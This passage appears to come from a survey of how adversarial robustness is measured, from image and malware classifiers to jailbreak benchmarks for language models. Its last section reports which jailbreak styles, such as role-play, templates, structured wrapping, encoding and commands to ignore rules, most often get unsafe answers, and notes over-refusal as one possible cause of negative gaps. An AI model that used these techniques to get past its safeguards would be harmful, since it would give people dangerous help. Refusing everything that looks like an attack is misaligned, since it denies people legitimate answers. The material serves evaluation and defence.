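When Kang and colleagues raised the budget for L∞ adversarial training from 4 to 32 steps, the networks' UAR against L∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but their mUAR fell from 42.3 to 31.8. The networks had become less robust to the other attacks on average, and testing with L∞ attacks alone would have missed this. An undefended network had an mUAR of 14.0, and the best of those trained on L2 attacks reached 50.7. An expanded version of the benchmark, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen* (2019), has nineteen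 attacks and scores models by "unforeseen adversarial accuracy".

MultiRobustBench covers nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. Dai and colleagues divide a model's accuracy under each attack by the best accuracy any model could achieve under it, and call the result the competitiveness ratio:

average score = 100 × mean over attacks of (model's accuracy / best accuracy)

worst-case score = 100 × smallest value of (model's accuracy / best accuracy)

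Nobody knows the best possible accuracy, so the score instead uses the accuracy of a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, adversarially trained against the same attack. A larger model can therefore score above 100 on some attacks. Unlike UAR, the average score is a mean of ratios, so it is more sensitive to attacks that the ResNet-18 handles badly.

Among 16 defended CIFAR-10 models, the highest average score was 67.76 and the highest worst-case score was 3.30. Since the reference accuracy can't be above 100%, even the model with the 3.30 score got at most 3.3% of images right under its worst attack, compared with 10% for guessing. The three models with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth to sixth on average score and had the lowest clean accuracy of all 16. A developer would therefore pick a different model from this leaderboard depending on how the results are combined. Each model's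 worst case here is a single attack applied to all images, and choosing the most damaging of the 180 attacks for each image could only lower accuracy further.

One weakness of a worst-case score is that it can depend on a single attack. When Dai and colleagues tracked a defence through training, its average score improved while its worst-case score declined. The decline came entirely from elastic warping, and the worst-case score rose for each of the other attack types.

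Both benchmarks measure accuracy under attack, not the fall from clean accuracy, so a model can score higher just because its clean accuracy is higher. Their scales also depend on how well adversarial training currently works. If it works poorly against an attack, the reference accuracy is low, and a mediocre model can get a high score for that attack.

Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, compare the damage each attack does with the size of its change to the image, without using a reference model. They measure that size with L2 and with LPIPS, a distance designed to follow human perception. An attack on an object detector may hide an object, mislabel it or shift the box drawn around it, so they score location and classification errors separately. This shows which attacks do more damage for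 the same visible change, but readers must still decide how much a misplaced box matters compared with a wrong label.

### Averages over models

Researchers who want to rank attacks instead average each attack's severity over many models. The result depends on which models they include. Zhang, Liu and Dong tested FGSM and HopSkipJump, a query attack, on twelve kinds of intrusion detector. FGSM needs a gradient, so it couldn't run on the five detectors built partly or wholly from decision trees. It had an average success rate of 84% on the other seven, while HopSkipJump averaged 82% on all twelve. On the same seven detectors, HopSkipJump averaged 71%. If FGSM's five missing results count as failures, its average drops to 49%. FGSM is therefore the better attack only if the attacker won't face a decision tree.

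In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) average results separately for defended and undefended models. They ran nine transfer attacks on 78 CIFAR-10 models and 85 ImageNet models. They built the altered images on either an undefended substitute model or a defended one, which was the model with median robustness among the defended models they collected. They use "accuracy degradation" to mean the error under attack, but give the fall from clean accuracy in brackets. The table shows the average fall on CIFAR-10 in percentage points.

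| Attack | Undefended targets, undefended substitute | Defended targets, undefended substitute | Undefended targets, defended substitute | Defended targets, defended substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | 92.45 | 3.06 | 85.91 | 6.37 |
| AutoAttack | 90.59 | 1.59 | 10.57 | 12.77 |
| Admix | 90.28 | 4.25 | 19.86 | 15.56 |
| PGN | 89.42 | 3.74 | 19.52 | 16.02 |
| OPS | 81.61 | 4.61 | 9.55 | 10.12 |
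| VNI-FGSM | 79.57 | 3.40 | 23.84 | 17.19 |
| CDTP | 75.78 | 1.03 | 1.60 | 1.65 |
| BIA | 39.90 | 1.00 | 9.40 | 0.83 |
| SSAH | 3.28 | 0.14 | 7.44 | 0.52 |
| Mean | 71.43 | 2.54 | 20.85 | 9.00 |

The ranking of the attacks changes with the target. When the attacker uses an undefended substitute, LGV ranks first against undefended models but fifth against defended ones, while OPS moves from fifth to first. The three weakest attacks keep their places. The five largest falls in accuracy on defended models are within 1.6 points of each other, so their order might change with another collection of models. The change in ranking is clearer with a defended substitute, where LGV is far ahead against undefended models but sixth against defended ones. Fenaux and colleagues think this is because LGV continues to train the substitute at a high learning rate, which may undo the earlier adversarial training.

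On ImageNet, with undefended substitutes, Admix is first against undefended models and OPS against defended ones. CDTP drops from fourth place to last.

A single average over all the models would have been misleading because 66 of the 78 CIFAR-10 models are defended, but only 17 of the 85 ImageNet models are. With undefended substitutes, the mean fall in accuracy over the nine attacks is larger on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, both for undefended models (71.4 points against 33.2) and for defended ones (2.5 against 1.7). Averaged over all models, however, the fall would be 13.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 26.9 on ImageNet, which would make the ImageNet models look about twice as vulnerable.

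The choice of substitute matters as much as the choice of attack. Earlier benchmarks of transfer attacks used only undefended substitutes, and with those the strongest attack lowers the accuracy of the defended CIFAR-10 models by 4.61 points. With a defended substitute, the strongest attack lowers it by 17.19 points, or 3.7 times as much.

An attacker therefore benefits from knowing whether the target is defended. Fenaux and colleagues use game theory to calculate how much. In their model, the attacker picks an attack and a substitute, the defender picks a defended or an undefended model, and neither sees the other's choice. They look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing only its own. At the equilibrium for ImageNet, the attacker uses VNI-FGSM with a defended substitute 96% of the time and OPS with an undefended one the other 4%, while the defender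 uses an undefended model 12% of the time. These percentages are weights for a weighted mean, calculated from what each side stands to gain, so they don't require a record of past attacks.

If the defender announces its choice, the attacker can match it, and expected accuracy on ImageNet falls by another 0.18 points. On CIFAR-10, the announcement does not lower expected accuracy, because the defender's best choice is always a defended model. When the attacker has only one attack, announcing the choice lowers accuracy in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and data set, by at most 1.04 points. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security, but in these experiments revealing that a model is defended lowered accuracy very little.

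## Comparing a defended model with an undefended one

Suppose an attack lowers the accuracy of an undefended model from 0.95 to 0.05, and that of a defended model of the same kind from 0.85 to 0.55. Severity is 0.90 for the undefended model and 0.30 for the defended one, a reduction of two thirds. However, the defence also lowered accuracy on clean inputs from 0.95 to 0.85. Neither severity includes this loss, because each model's fall is measured from its own accuracy on clean inputs.

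### Measuring from the undefended baseline

Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification*, measure the loss from the undefended model's clean accuracy to the defended model's accuracy under attack. They write p for the undefended model's clean accuracy, γ for the clean accuracy that the defence costs, and α for the attack's success rate on inputs that the defended model gets right when clean:

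δ = p − (p − γ)(1 − α) = γ + (p − γ)α

The term (p − γ)α is the defended model's severity, so δ is the severity plus the clean accuracy lost. In the example, δ is 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40, compared with a loss of 0.90 for the undefended model. The defence therefore helps a great deal under attack, though by less than the difference in severity.

The group's own defence, BUZz, passes the image to several networks, each of which transforms it differently, and gives a label only if they all agree. On CIFAR-10, an undefended network has a clean accuracy of 0.93. With four networks, BUZz has a clean accuracy of 0.81 and the attack succeeds 14% of the time. With eight, clean accuracy is 0.76 and the attack succeeds 7% of the time. Going from four networks to eight therefore cuts severity by about half, from about 0.11 to about 0.05, but lowers δ only from 0.23 to 0.22, because the extra networks reduce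 clean accuracy by almost as much as they reduce severity.

Since p is the same for every defence, ranking defences by δ is the same as ranking them by accuracy under attack. A defended model whose accuracy falls from 0.60 to 0.55 under attack has a δ of 0.40, and so does one whose accuracy falls from 0.85 to 0.55. Mahmood and colleagues therefore report δ together with the defended model's clean accuracy.

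Readers need the undefended model's accuracy to calculate δ, and Bunzel found that papers on defences rarely report it. For the defended models on RobustBench, Bunzel looked up the clean accuracy of an undefended network with the same or a similar design. The table adds the average clean loss to the average severity, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Clean, defended | Under attack, defended | Severity | Clean loss | Total |
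|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 91.79 | 76.36 | 15.43 | 3.50 | 18.93 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 87.49 | 53.44 | 34.05 | 7.59 | 41.64 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 66.61 | 32.12 | 34.49 | 17.47 | 51.96 |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 73.12 | 46.69 | 26.43 | 8.52 | 34.95 |

At 8/255, the average severity is almost the same on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the total loss is ten points larger on CIFAR-100. Part of that difference may come from how defended models were matched with undefended ones, since only 10 of the 38 CIFAR-100 models had a published figure for an undefended model of exactly the same design. For those ten, the average clean loss was 13.96 points.

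The loss in clean accuracy also depends on which undefended model is the reference. The average defended CIFAR-10 model in the L∞ ranking loses 7.59 points compared with an undefended model of the same design, and 12.01 points compared with the best undefended classifier of any design. The same-design comparison is better for studying what the defence does to a network. For someone choosing a model to deploy, the better reference is the model they would otherwise use, which may be the best available classifier.

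### How common attacks must be for a defence to pay

When an attacker alters a random share q of the inputs, overall accuracy, A0 − qS, is 0.95 − 0.90q for the undefended model and 0.85 − 0.30q for the defended one. They are equal when

q = (0.95 − 0.85) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 1/6

The defended model is more accurate overall only if the attacker alters more than one input in six. At a share of 5%, the undefended model is ahead by 0.905 to 0.835. At 30%, the defended model is ahead by 0.76 to 0.68. In general,

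break-even share = clean accuracy lost / (clean accuracy lost + accuracy gained under attack)

which here is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.50).

Bunzel's averages give rough break-even shares for real models. If the attack reduces the undefended network's accuracy to zero, as AutoAttack does to the one on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, an average defended model has higher overall accuracy when the attack share is above 12% on CIFAR-10 and 35% on CIFAR-100 (both at 8/255), and 15% on ImageNet. For the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, the break-even share is only about 4%.

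Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, derive a simpler version of the break-even condition. They assume that every attack on the undefended model succeeds and that the defended model is as accurate under attack as on clean inputs. If the undefended model has accuracy A, the defence costs z, and a share p of inputs are attacks, the two models break even when

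pA = z

If the undefended model has 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs are under attack, the defence may lower clean accuracy by at most 0.95 points, to 94.05%. Both assumptions favour the defence, so the condition is a useful first filter, because a defence that fails it will also fail under more realistic assumptions, at least when all errors count equally. In the example at the start of this section, the condition gives a break-even share of 10.5%. The true share is higher, at one in six, because the defended model still loses 30 points under attack.

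Errors often differ in how much harm they do. Raff and colleagues give the example of a system that approves loans. If it wrongly approves an honest applicant, the lender can often recover some of the money, but an attacker may already have moved it out of reach. If an error under attack does c times as much harm as an ordinary one, the odds of attack at which the defence breaks even are divided by c. In the running example, those odds are 1 to 5 when both errors are equally harmful and 1 to 50 when an error under attack is ten times as harmful, so the break-even share drops from 17% to about 2%.

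Training a defended model also costs more. If D is the extra training cost per prediction and all errors cost the same, Raff's group calculate that the defence is worthwhile only if each error costs at least D / (pA − z). When pA is less than z, the defence isn't worthwhile however much errors cost. They estimate that the extra computing for a robust model is 100 to over 1,000 times the usual amount, but this varies widely. In the malware experiments by Li and colleagues, which started from an already trained detector, most defences took three to five times as long to train, and one took 77 times as long.

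Raff's group conclude that most companies should not build robust models, mainly because they consider attacks rare and often preventable by other means. Carlini and colleagues accept that when attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be too much. A weakness of both arguments is that the share of inputs that are attacks can change. Attackers have more reason to target a model that fails 95% of the time under attack, so a share measured before anyone discovers the weakness may underestimate the share afterwards.

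### Scores for improvement

Researchers often report how much a defence improves on the undefended model, and they use at least three formulas. The simplest is the gain in accuracy under attack. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2021) calls this "defense accuracy improvement" and uses it to test nine defences against attackers who could not see the model's parameters. Seven of the nine gained less than 25 percentage points. The researchers judge a gain by how accurate the undefended network already is under attack. If it gets 99% of the altered images right, they accept a gain of zero, but if it gets 40% right, they expect at least 25 points.

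The other two formulas come from Le, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarial Robustness Network Intrusion Detection Based on Multi-Model Ensemble Approach*. One divides the gain by the undefended model's accuracy under attack:

percentage gain = 100 × (A1 defended − A1 undefended) / A1 undefended

The other compares the severities, which they call robustness gaps:

percentage of gap closed = 100 × (S undefended − S defended) / S undefended

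The table shows all three for the defended model from the start of the section and for two others. The undefended model's accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.05 in every case.

| Defended model | δ | Gain under attack | Percentage gain | Gap closed | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 → 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1,000% | 67% | 17% |
| 0.40 → 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 700% | 100% | 61% |
| 0.95 → 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 100% | 6% | 0% |

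The percentage gain depends heavily on how badly the undefended model does. An increase in accuracy under attack from 0.05 to 0.10 is a 100% gain, although the defended model still gets nine out of ten attacked inputs wrong, while an increase from 0.60 to 0.90 is only a 50% gain. Neither the percentage gain nor the absolute gain accounts for clean accuracy.

The percentage of the gap closed has a worse fault, because it rewards a defence for losing clean accuracy. The reduction in severity is the sum of two parts:

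S undefended − S defended = accuracy gained under attack + clean accuracy lost

For the model whose accuracy is 0.40 with or without an attack, this is 0.35 + 0.55 = 0.90, so it closes the whole gap. But 0.55 of that improvement is accuracy lost on clean inputs. The score ranks this model above the one that falls from 0.85 to 0.55, even though this model is less accurate both on clean inputs and under attack.

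### A defence that closed the gap by lowering accuracy

The experiments by Le's group show this fault in practice. They tested a defence for intrusion detectors that combines adversarial training, an ensemble of differently trained models, a median filter that smooths the input, and an adjustment that lowers the detector's confidence when an input looks unusual. They applied it to two neural networks (TabNet and a residual MLP) and two models built from decision trees (XGBoost and LightGBM), using the data sets RT_IOT2022 (traffic from internet-connected devices) and Web_IDS23 (web traffic).

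In the table, accuracy under attack is the average over six tests: FGSM, PGD, two kinds of random noise, deleting random features, and swapping random features. The last column uses the break-even formula from this section.

| Data set and model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gap closed | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT_IOT2022, XGBoost | 0.995 → 0.775 | 0.562 → 0.771 | 99% | 51% |
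| RT_IOT2022, LightGBM | 0.995 → 0.777 | 0.451 → 0.770 | 99% | 41% |
| RT_IOT2022, residual MLP | 0.987 → 0.980 | 0.944 → 0.970 | 78% | 21% |
| RT_IOT2022, TabNet | 0.979 → 0.767 | 0.911 → 0.765 | 96% | never pays |
| Web_IDS23, XGBoost | 0.983 → 0.559 | 0.411 → 0.545 | 97% | 76% |
| Web_IDS23, LightGBM | 0.447 → 0.553 | 0.187 → 0.519 | 87% | 0% |
| Web_IDS23, residual MLP | 0.978 → 0.963 | 0.760 → 0.861 | 53% | 13% |
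| Web_IDS23, TabNet | 0.887 → 0.542 | 0.483 → 0.531 | 97% | 88% |

*Arrows run from the undefended to the defended model.*

On RT_IOT2022, the defence closed 96% of TabNet's gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, but it also lowered accuracy under attack from 0.911 to 0.765. By the paper's other formula, TabNet's accuracy fell by roughly 18% to 20% under most of the attacks. The paper's two improvement scores therefore conflict on whether the defence helped TabNet. The residual MLP closed the smallest share of its gap on both data sets, but it was the most accurate defended model both with and without an attack.

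The percentage gain is also misleading. Under FGSM on RT_IOT2022, the defence raised LightGBM's accuracy from 0.170 to 0.766, a gain of 350%, and XGBoost's from 0.277 to 0.765, a gain of 176%. The two defended models are almost equally accurate, and LightGBM's percentage gain is twice as large only because its accuracy started lower.

The median filter probably caused most of the clean loss. It replaces each feature with the median of that feature and its two neighbours in the list, although the order of features in a flow record has no meaning. On RT_IOT2022, turning on the filter lowered accuracy from about 0.99 to 0.78, which is close to the clean accuracy of three of the four defended models. The confidence adjustment can't change accuracy, because mixing the detector's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class leaves the most probable class the same.

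Reviewers asked how the defended models performed in absolute terms and whether the full defence beat simpler ones. In the published version, Le and colleagues put clean accuracy and accuracy under attack first and warn that a model can appear robust because its clean accuracy has collapsed. They also no longer recommend the full defence as a default. On Web_IDS23, XGBoost with adversarial training alone had an average accuracy under attack of about 0.92, compared with 0.54 for the full defence, and kept nearly all of its clean accuracy. On RT_IOT2022, the defended tree models and TabNet almost completely failed to recognise several classes of traffic, even without an attack, and the average hid these failures.

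### Which inputs a success rate covers

An attack success rate usually covers only the inputs that a model gets right before the attack, so two models' rates cover different inputs. In the running example, the undefended model's rate is 900 out of 950 and the defended model's is 300 out of 850.

Measuring attack success only on the inputs a model classifies correctly when clean can favour the less accurate model. Suppose a test set contains 800 easy inputs and 100 hard ones, and an attack succeeds on 25% of the easy inputs and 90% of the hard ones. A model that classifies all 900 correctly when clean has an attack success rate of 290/900, or 32%. A model that classifies only the easy ones correctly has a rate of 200/800, or 25%. The second model looks more robust, but it does no better on the easy inputs and gets all the hard ones wrong even without an attack.

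Djilani and colleagues avoid the mismatch by counting changed predictions over all inputs. Li's group avoid it by using their common sample, the malware that all nine of their models detect at the same false-alarm rate. The models were versions of one detector that its developers retrain every month to keep up with new malware.

PGD succeeded on every file against the undefended detector. Adversarial training with a PGD budget of 2/255 cut its success rate to 3.2% at the same budget, but the attack still succeeded on 75.9% of files at 8/255. The training gave no protection against MalGuise, which rewrites the program file itself. MalGuise succeeded on 12.9% of files against the undefended detector and 13.8% against the one trained with PGD.

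Training on files altered by MalGuise lowered that attack's success rate, but results on the common sample don't show the full effect of this training. One version of the model was trained only on altered copies of recent malware, and another was also trained on altered copies of older malware. The table estimates each version's recall under attack by applying the attack's success rate against that version to all the malware the version detects.

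| Detector | Clean recall | MalGuise success rate | Estimated recall under attack | Estimated severity | Loss from undefended clean recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 70.3% | 12.9% | 61.2% | 9.1 points | 9.1 points |
| Trained on altered recent files | 70.0% | 5.1% | 66.4% | 3.6 points | 3.9 points |
| Trained on altered recent and older files | 31.3% | 3.2% | 30.3% | 1.0 point | 40.0 points |

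The last version has the lowest attack success rate and severity, but it misses more than two thirds of malware before any attack. Li's group therefore reports clean recall beside the success rates, and recommends the version trained only on altered recent files.

The estimates are probably too favourable. As Li's group acknowledge, the version with the lowest recall largely determines the common sample, which therefore contains only malware that is easy to detect. Of the data set's 1,337 malware files from September 2024, only 54 were in the common sample at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Easily detected files tend to score well above the threshold, so an attack must lower their scores more to evade detection. This probably favours the better detectors most, because the sample leaves out more of the borderline files that they detect. The sample would also change if the researchers added or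 removed a version.

To avoid these problems, a tester can report recall under attack over all the malware in the test set, alongside clean recall. Recall then has the same denominator for every detector, and files that a detector missed before the attack still count as misses.

### Defences that may reject an input

Some defences refuse to classify inputs that look suspicious, so the tester has to decide whether a rejection counts as right or wrong. Suppose a defended model gives these results on 1,000 inputs:

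| | Right | Wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 850 | 50 | 100 |
| Under attack | 350 | 150 | 500 |

The severity can be anything from 0 to 0.50:

| How the tester counts rejections | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Left out of the count | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Always right | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Wrong when clean, right under attack | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |

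*Playing it Safe* (2019) uses the rule in the last row, on the reasoning that a model should answer ordinary inputs but may decline altered ones. Under this rule, a model that rejects everything has an error of 100% on clean inputs and 0% under attack, so its severity is −1, the best possible value, although it never gives an answer. Mahmood and Nguyen's group avoids this by counting a rejection as correct only if the defence classifies the clean version correctly. A model that rejects everything then has an accuracy of zero in both conditions.

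A defence that rejects every attacked input also rejects those the model would have classified correctly. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) points out that adversarially trained models classify more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, so it proposes rejecting inputs that the model is likely to get wrong, whether or not someone has altered them.

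How serious a rejection is may also depend on how much the input has changed. Carlini's group note that some users can accept a refusal to classify very noisy inputs, while others need an answer whenever the noise is ordinary. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) counts a rejection as an error only if the change is smaller than a chosen fraction of the budget. Varying the fraction from 0 to 1 gives a curve. At 0, the model may reject any altered input without penalty, and at 1, every rejection is an error.

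A malware detector can raise an alarm when it rejects an input. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) tested Android malware detectors that use a second model to flag suspicious apps. They scored the detectors twice, once leaving out flagged apps that the main classifier considered harmless and once treating those apps as malicious. For a defence called PAD-SMA, the attack success rate was 100% with these apps left out and 3.32% with them treated as malicious.

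The 100% and 3.32% success rates come from the same attack on the same apps. The attack fooled the main classifier every time, but the second model flagged 96.68% of the altered apps. Excluding the flagged apps leaves only those that got past both models, so the success rate has to be 100%. Counting them as failures gives 3.32%, which is more informative but applies only to an attacker who doesn't know about the second model. An adaptive attack that targeted both models succeeded on 94.56% of the malware.

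Treating flagged apps as malicious also means counting flagged harmless apps as false alarms. This raised PAD-SMA's false-alarm rate from 7.86% to 10.43%, and that of another defence, ICNN, from 3.24% to 10.63%. A tester hides these extra false alarms by counting rejections as caught malware under attack but leaving them out of the clean results. Carlini's group suggest plotting how clean accuracy falls as the defence rejects more inputs, so that users can choose the threshold.

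### Sampling error

A severity measured on a sample of inputs also contains some chance variation. In the worked example used earlier for the basic formulas, an attack on 1,000 inputs turned 300 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right. Each input contributes 1 to the fall if the model loses it, −1 if the model gains it, and 0 otherwise. With L losses and G gains among n inputs, the standard error is

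√( ((L + G)/n − S²) / n ) = √( (0.32 − 0.0784) / 1,000 ) = 0.0155

A 95% margin is about twice the standard error, so the severity is 0.28 ± 0.03. Halving the margin takes four times as many inputs.

The formula uses the losses and gains separately, and these can't be worked out from the two accuracies alone. Treating 0.90 and 0.62 as results from two unrelated samples gives a margin of 0.035, which is slightly too wide because both accuracies come from the same inputs. If the attack skips inputs that the model already gets wrong, G is zero and the standard error is √(S(1 − S)/n), which can be calculated from published figures.

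Small samples can make a comparison of defences unreliable. The smallest common sample that Li's group used had 54 files, so one file changes a success rate by almost two percentage points, and a rate of 5% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Averaged over five months and three false-alarm rates, MalGuise succeeded on 5.1% of files against one defended version and 3.2% against the other. The version with the lower average did better in 12 of the 15 combinations, but these are not independent tests, because the same files are tested at several thresholds and a detector that catches a file at a strict threshold also catches it at a looser one.

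Comparing two models also requires knowing how often they fail on the same inputs. Suppose that, out of 1,000 inputs, an attack makes one defended model misclassify 300 it had classified correctly and another 270, and neither model gains any correct answers. The severities are 0.30 and 0.27, each with a margin of error of about 0.03. The overlap between these margins doesn't settle whether the difference of 0.03 is real.

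| Inputs that both models lose | Inputs that only one model loses | Difference in severity |
|---|---|---|
| 270 | 30 | 0.03 ± 0.01 |
| 81 (as expected by chance) | 408 | 0.03 ± 0.04 |
| 0 | 570 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

A paired comparison takes the difference between the two models on each original input and averages these differences. The altered versions may differ because the attacker fits them to each model, but the results can still be paired by original input. In the first row, the second model is correct under attack on 30 inputs that the first model gets wrong, and it does no worse on any other, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the other rows, each model is correct on many inputs that the other gets wrong, and a new sample could easily reverse their ranking.

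The tester should make separate paired comparisons of the defended and undefended models, one for clean accuracy and one for accuracy under attack. Comparing only their severities would again count clean accuracy lost to the defence as an improvement.

These margins account only for the choice of test inputs. Retraining the same model with different random starting values can also change the result, so Le's group repeated their runs to check. On RT_IOT2022, many of the gains for XGBoost and LightGBM were statistically significant, including those under PGD, but the gains when features were swapped were not consistently significant. On Web_IDS23, the gains under PGD were significant for only some models.

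## Severity of attacks on language models

A language model answers in free text, so there is often no stored label to check its answer against. Some tasks, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, do have right answers, and testers can still use accuracy and the performance drop rate for these. They can't do this for a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. A judge has to decide whether each answer is acceptable. The judge is often another language model, because a benchmark can produce many thousands of answers.

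### The resilience gap

MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, introduced the resilience gap in 2025. The tester sends a model a set of harmful requests in plain words, then sends the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks:

resilience gap = acceptable share of answers to plain requests − acceptable share under attack

The gap is calculated like the fall in accuracy, but it counts acceptable answers instead of correct ones. If a model gives acceptable answers to 95 of 100 plain requests and 70 of 100 rewritten ones, its gap is 25 points. Refusals and replies that steer the user towards something harmless count as acceptable.

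*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that gives each answer two scores from 0 to 2. The first measures how far the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable, and the second how far it helps someone carry it out. A 2 on either score makes the answer unsafe, although only the second score applies to privacy and sexual content. An answer that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it is therefore unsafe, whereas a judge that only looked for a refusal at the start would count it as safe.

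Their attack success rate is the share of all answers under attack that are unsafe, including answers to requests that the model also answered unsafely in their plain form. It is therefore the error rate under attack. The resilience gap is this rate minus the unsafe share for plain requests.

### Eight systems and eleven attacks

Version 1.0 of the benchmark covers eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The team used 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven hazard categories, and twelve attacks from published work and practitioners. They excluded one attack from the results because the judge couldn't assess it properly. The attacker sends a single prompt and knows nothing about the model's internals. MLCommons keeps the rewritten prompts secret so that developers can't train their models on them.

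Across all systems and the remaining eleven attacks, unsafe answers rose 7.57 points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. Acceptable answers fell by 8.5% in relative terms.

The three small systems (Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B and Qwen 2.5 7B) had an average gap of about 21 points. Among the five larger ones, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points, and MiniMax M2.7's gap was not negative. If each system counts equally, the five larger ones must have averaged about zero or slightly less, so the small systems account for all of the overall gap. If five systems had been small and three large, with the same two averages, the overall gap would have been about 13 points. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the drop from 19.8 points in the 2025 version as progress in safety, because the systems, requests, attacks and judge all changed.

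The measured gap for Qwen may be too large, because one attack used Qwen to write its prompts and the team had also used Qwen to choose the attacks' settings. If 30% of Qwen's answers under attack were unsafe, removing the attack with Qwen-written prompts could lower that figure by up to 7 percentage points.

The results by hazard, in percentages and percentage points, cover all eight systems:

| Hazard | Resilience gap | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, under attack |
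|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56 | 16.67 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65 | 17.85 |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85 | 20.45 |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29 | 16.87 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21 | 14.78 |
| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06 | 22.66 |
| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46 | 19.74 |
| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71 | 21.79 |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71 | 20.60 |
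| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06 | 16.05 |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31 | 17.67 |

The unsafe shares under attack are all within eight points of each other, so the size of the gap depends mostly on how the systems handled the plain requests. Maple and colleagues explain that an attack has more refusals to overcome on the hazards that systems refuse most often. They add that hazards with many unsafe plain answers have less room to get worse, but this explains little here, because the changes still differ relative to where the systems started. The share of acceptable answers fell by 15% from its starting level of 98% for violent crime, and rose by 3% from its starting level of 80% for sexual content, both in relative terms.

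Each plain percentage in the table comes from only 192 answers (24 requests to eight systems), so the 1.56% for violent crimes is three answers. The requests were also far from a random sample. The team ran about 12,000 candidates on twelve systems, kept those that at least two systems answered unsafely, and gave preference to those that most systems answered safely. This selection left refusals that the attacks could try to overcome, but it also means 11.08% is not the rate at which these systems unsafely answer harmful requests in general.

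The overall gap is also an average over attacks of very different strength. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding tricks, direct commands to ignore the rules, and small changes to the text produced them between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time, barely above the rate for plain requests. An attacker who used only role-play and templates would produce an average gap of about 25 points.

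*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) rewrote harmful tasks from the same MLCommons collection in literary and scholarly styles. Across 31 leading models, the rate of unsafe answers rose by about 52 points, from 3.84% to 55.75%. The two benchmarks used different models, judges and selections of tasks, so the style of the attacks can't explain the whole difference between 52 points and 7.57. But a reader who saw only the smaller figure would think current models withstand jailbreaks much better than a reader who saw only the larger one.

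### Negative gaps

A negative gap means that the judge found fewer unsafe answers to the attacked requests than to the plain ones, because the attacks turned more unsafe answers into acceptable ones than the reverse. This can happen because the benchmark also rewrites requests that already get unsafe answers without an attack. A real attacker could send both versions and keep the more useful answer, in which case the jailbreaks could only help.

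Some of the small gaps may be due to chance. GPT-OSS 120B has a gap of 3.3 points, but the margin of error on one system's plain rate is nearly four points, given 264 plain requests and an unsafe rate of 11%. The gap of −2.64 points for sexual content may also be due to chance, because the standard error of the plain rate alone is about 2.9 points.

Maple and colleagues suggest four main causes for the three negative systems: real robustness, failure to understand the rewritten request, errors by the judge, and refusal of anything that looks like an attack. Their results can't distinguish between these. For three of the causes, a tester could do so by rewriting harmless requests in the same way:

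| Cause | Harmful request, rewritten | Harmless request, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises the harm | Refuses | Helps |
| The model doesn't understand the text | Gives an irrelevant answer | Gives an irrelevant answer |
| The model refuses whatever looks like an attack | Refuses | Refuses |

People would have to read a sample of the judge's decisions to find its errors. In future, MLCommons may test separately whether a system refuses because a request is harmful or because of the form of the attack.

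Failure to understand the prompts seems unlikely to be the main cause for these three systems. They are among the larger ones, and the largest gaps were in the smaller systems, which should have more trouble with encoded or complicated prompts. Failure to understand may still explain part of the weak results for encoding attacks. If a model can't decode a request, its harmless reply isn't evidence of how well its safety training works, and a more capable successor might decode the request and comply.

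At least one of the three models is even less likely to be robust to attacks in general. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98% to 100% of cases in every high-risk area they tested. The model's negative gap therefore applies only to the benchmark's fixed list of attacks and requests, and a different attacker can do far better.

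### Systems that refuse everything

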